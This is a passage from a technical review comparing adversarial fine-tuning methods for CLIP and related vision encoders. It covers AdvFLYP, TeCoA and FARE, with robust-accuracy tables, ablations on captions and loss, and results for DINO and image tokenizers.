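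Xing and colleagues tested ViT-B/32 models on 14 datasets, none of them ImageNet. Most of the table gives robust accuracy averaged over three attacks (PGD, AutoAttack and CW, another gradient-based attack). AutoAttack also has its own column because it is the strictest test.

| Model | Clean | AutoAttack, 1/255 | Three attacks, 1/255 | Three attacks, 2/255 | Three attacks, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
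| Original CLIP | 62.0 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| TeCoA | 51.4 | 32.2 | 33.0 | 17.7 | 4.1 |
| AdvFLYP | 54.3 | 34.9 | 35.6 | 20.1 | 5.9 |
| AdvFLYP with penalties | 55.8 | 37.7 | 38.4 | 21.7 | 5.9 |

More precisely, AdvFLYP averages 35.61% at 1/255, and 38.39% with the penalties. Plain AdvFLYP beat TeCoA by 2.9 points on clean images and 2.6 under attack. With the penalties, it led by 4.5 and 5.4 points and kept 90% of CLIP's original clean accuracy, compared with 83% for TeCoA.

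An average over three attacks can overstate a model's robustness, because a real attacker would use whichever attack works best. One rival method in the same comparison averaged 25.4% accuracy, with 37.9% under PGD but only 0.07% under AutoAttack. AdvFLYP does not have this problem, since its AutoAttack results at 1/255 are within a percentage point of its averages.

Most of AdvFLYP's advantage came from datasets that ImageNet labels cover poorly. On Stanford Cars, its plain version had 45.0% clean and 23.8% average robust accuracy, while TeCoA had 34.1% and 13.1%. On Oxford-IIIT Pet, TeCoA was ahead by 2.3 points on clean images and 4.0 under attack, probably because ImageNet contains many dog breeds. TeCoA was also much more robust on satellite images, with 14.1% robust accuracy compared to AdvFLYP's 5.2%.

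#### How secure the lead is

Plain AdvFLYP's lead over TeCoA on clean images may partly reflect tuning. When Schlarmann and colleagues retrained TeCoA, they gained 2.8 points of clean accuracy on unseen datasets over the original recipe, almost as much as that lead. Xing and colleagues based their TeCoA runs on TeCoA's released code.

Methods that hold the model close to a frozen copy of the original CLIP, including FARE, PMG-AFT, TRAG and the method from *LORE* (Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues, 2025), are a harder test. Xing and colleagues found FARE far less robust than AdvFLYP, measuring 21.0% accuracy for FARE under AutoAttack at ε = 1/255. But Schlarmann and colleagues, who developed FARE, measured 38.0% for their own version at the same ε on a similar set of datasets, so the weaker result may come from the training settings.

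Cui and colleagues later trained all the methods on the same captioned images, from CC3M, and used ε = 2/255 for both training and testing. With a CLIP ViT-B/16, AdvFLYP reached 57.0% clean and 29.0% robust accuracy, ahead of TeCoA's 50.9% and 25.9%. FARE was slightly better than AdvFLYP on both measures, at 59.4% and 30.1%, and PMG-AFT was more robust than either, at 32.5%. FARE also beat AdvFLYP on both measures with two other image-text models, CoCa and SigLIP. Cui and colleagues developed a rival method, TRAG, which ranked first in their comparison, but the results still suggest that much of AdvFLYP's original advantage came from its training data.

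### Separating the captions from the loss

AdvFLYP changes the images, the texts and the loss at once, and Xing and colleagues ran ablations that partly separate the effects of these changes. The next table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 1/255 on the 14 datasets. Every run penalizes changes in similarities, and all but the second also include the feature penalty, which made almost no difference to TeCoA's robustness.

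| Images | Texts | Loss | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Class names | Classification (TeCoA) | 33.9 |
| ImageNet | Class names | Contrastive | 33.3 |
| ImageNet | Generated captions | Contrastive | 36.9 |
| Web | Web captions | Contrastive | 37.7 |

Changing only the loss reduced robust accuracy slightly. Replacing the class names with captions written by an image-text model for each ImageNet picture raised it by 3.6 points. Moving from captioned ImageNet to web pairs added another 0.8 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from the richer text, and little of it from matching the pretraining images.

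The second row is a flawed test of the loss, though. In a random batch of 256 ImageNet images, each image has about a 22% chance of sharing its class with another. Images that share a class have identical texts, but the contrastive loss still trains the model to tell them apart. The contrastive loss may work well only when each image has its own text, in which case captions and loss help together. Xing and colleagues could not test web images with TeCoA's classification loss, because those images have no class labels.

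Matching the fine-tuning data to CLIP's pretraining data seems to matter for clean accuracy. When Xing and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP without attacks on 100,000 image-text pairs from the web, average accuracy on the 14 datasets stayed almost the same, at 62.1%. With 100,000 labelled ImageNet images, the average fell to 60.5%, and accuracy on Stanford Cars fell from 52.1% to 46.6%.

Splitting the gradient of the attacked loss into two parts offers one explanation:

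$$\nabla_\theta L(x+\delta)=\nabla_\theta L(x)+\nabla_\theta\big(L(x+\delta)-L(x)\big)$$

The first part comes from clean images and the second from the extra loss that the attack causes. Pretraining has already made the contrastive loss low on web pairs, so the first part should average close to zero and barely change the weights. On ImageNet labels, the first part is larger and moves the model towards its 1,000 classes even without an attack. AdvFLYP only approximately matches CLIP's pretraining, since it contrasts 256 pairs at a time instead of 32,768.

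Adversarial fine-tuning lowers clean accuracy whatever data is used. Plain AdvFLYP still lost 7.8 points, although clean fine-tuning on the same kind of data caused no loss. Most of the loss at ε = 1/255 therefore comes from training the model to resist the attack.

Copying CLIP's pretraining more closely did not always help. When Xing and colleagues also trained the text encoder, as pretraining does, robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 37.7% to 33.9% and clean accuracy from 55.8% to 53.8%. Larger batches of 512 or 1,024 images raised clean accuracy but lowered robust accuracy, possibly because the attack must perturb more images jointly in the same two steps.

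The amount of data had a clearer effect. With 100,000 pairs instead of a million, the version with penalties reached only 31.8% under AutoAttack, slightly below TeCoA on all of ImageNet. Accuracy was still rising at one million pairs, so a larger sample might improve both measures.

The penalty on similarities raised AutoAttack accuracy by 2.5 points and lowered clean accuracy by 0.4 points. The penalty on features raised clean accuracy by 3.2 points and left robust accuracy almost unchanged.

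### Zero-shot robustness at 4/255

AdvFLYP's results at ε = 1/255 are not comparable with the ImageNet and small-dataset results at 4/255. Under attacks at 4/255, its average robust accuracy falls to 5.9%, and AutoAttack alone reduces plain AdvFLYP to 4.2%. Xing and colleagues trained only at 1/255, so these figures show how poorly the robustness extends to larger attacks, not what AdvFLYP would achieve if trained at 4/255.

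Adversarial fine-tuning on labelled images of the target classes can give much higher robust accuracy than zero-shot classification. TeCoA's ViT-L, trained at 4/255, had zero-shot robust accuracy of 8.4% on Stanford Cars and 2.1% on FGVC Aircraft. Ngnawé and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller CLIP ViT-B on each dataset's labels, raising ε gradually to 4/255, and reached 58.6% and 33.9%. The attacks in the two tests differed, but not enough to explain gaps this large. A robust zero-shot classifier is mainly useful when the classes are unknown in advance or have no labelled images.

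### General features in DINO and other encoders

Supervised, MAE and DINO checkpoints have no text encoder, so they cannot classify by class name and have no zero-shot accuracy to lose. They can still lose general features that would help with other tasks, though the closest available measurement for DINO is surprisingly favourable.

In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) used FARE, which needs neither labels nor text, to fine-tune DINO and DINOv2 on ImageNet at ε = 4/255. They then tested whether the features agree with human judgements of similarity by having each model pick which of two images people found closer to a reference image. On the NIGHTS dataset, DINO's accuracy rose from 90.2% to 90.9% on clean images and from 1.1% to 72.2% under attack. DINOv2's clean accuracy also rose.

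DINO may still have lost some of its general features. TeCoA's ViT-L, trained at 4/255, improved from 81.7% to 89.1% on the same test even though its zero-shot accuracy had dropped by 19 points. Judging overall similarity may depend on coarse features that adversarial training strengthens, whereas naming a car model needs finer ones.

Other encoders show a loss more like CLIP's. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (2026) studies tokenizers, networks that turn an image into a sequence of codes as input for another model. Adversarial fine-tuning on Imagenette labels gave the best clean and robust accuracy on Imagenette, but when the same tokenizer was put back into a larger image-text model, clean performance on other tasks fell severely. Fine-tuning without labels preserved more of that performance, even with an ε twice as large.

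*Robustness Tokens* (2025) reports that DINOv2 is extremely vulnerable to attacks that disrupt its features without targeting any particular task, and proposes adding trained tokens to the network's input as a defence. No study seems to have adversarially fine-tuned DINOv3 or MAE on one dataset and then measured classification on others. A nearest-neighbour test on unseen datasets, before and after fine-tuning, would measure this without a text encoder.
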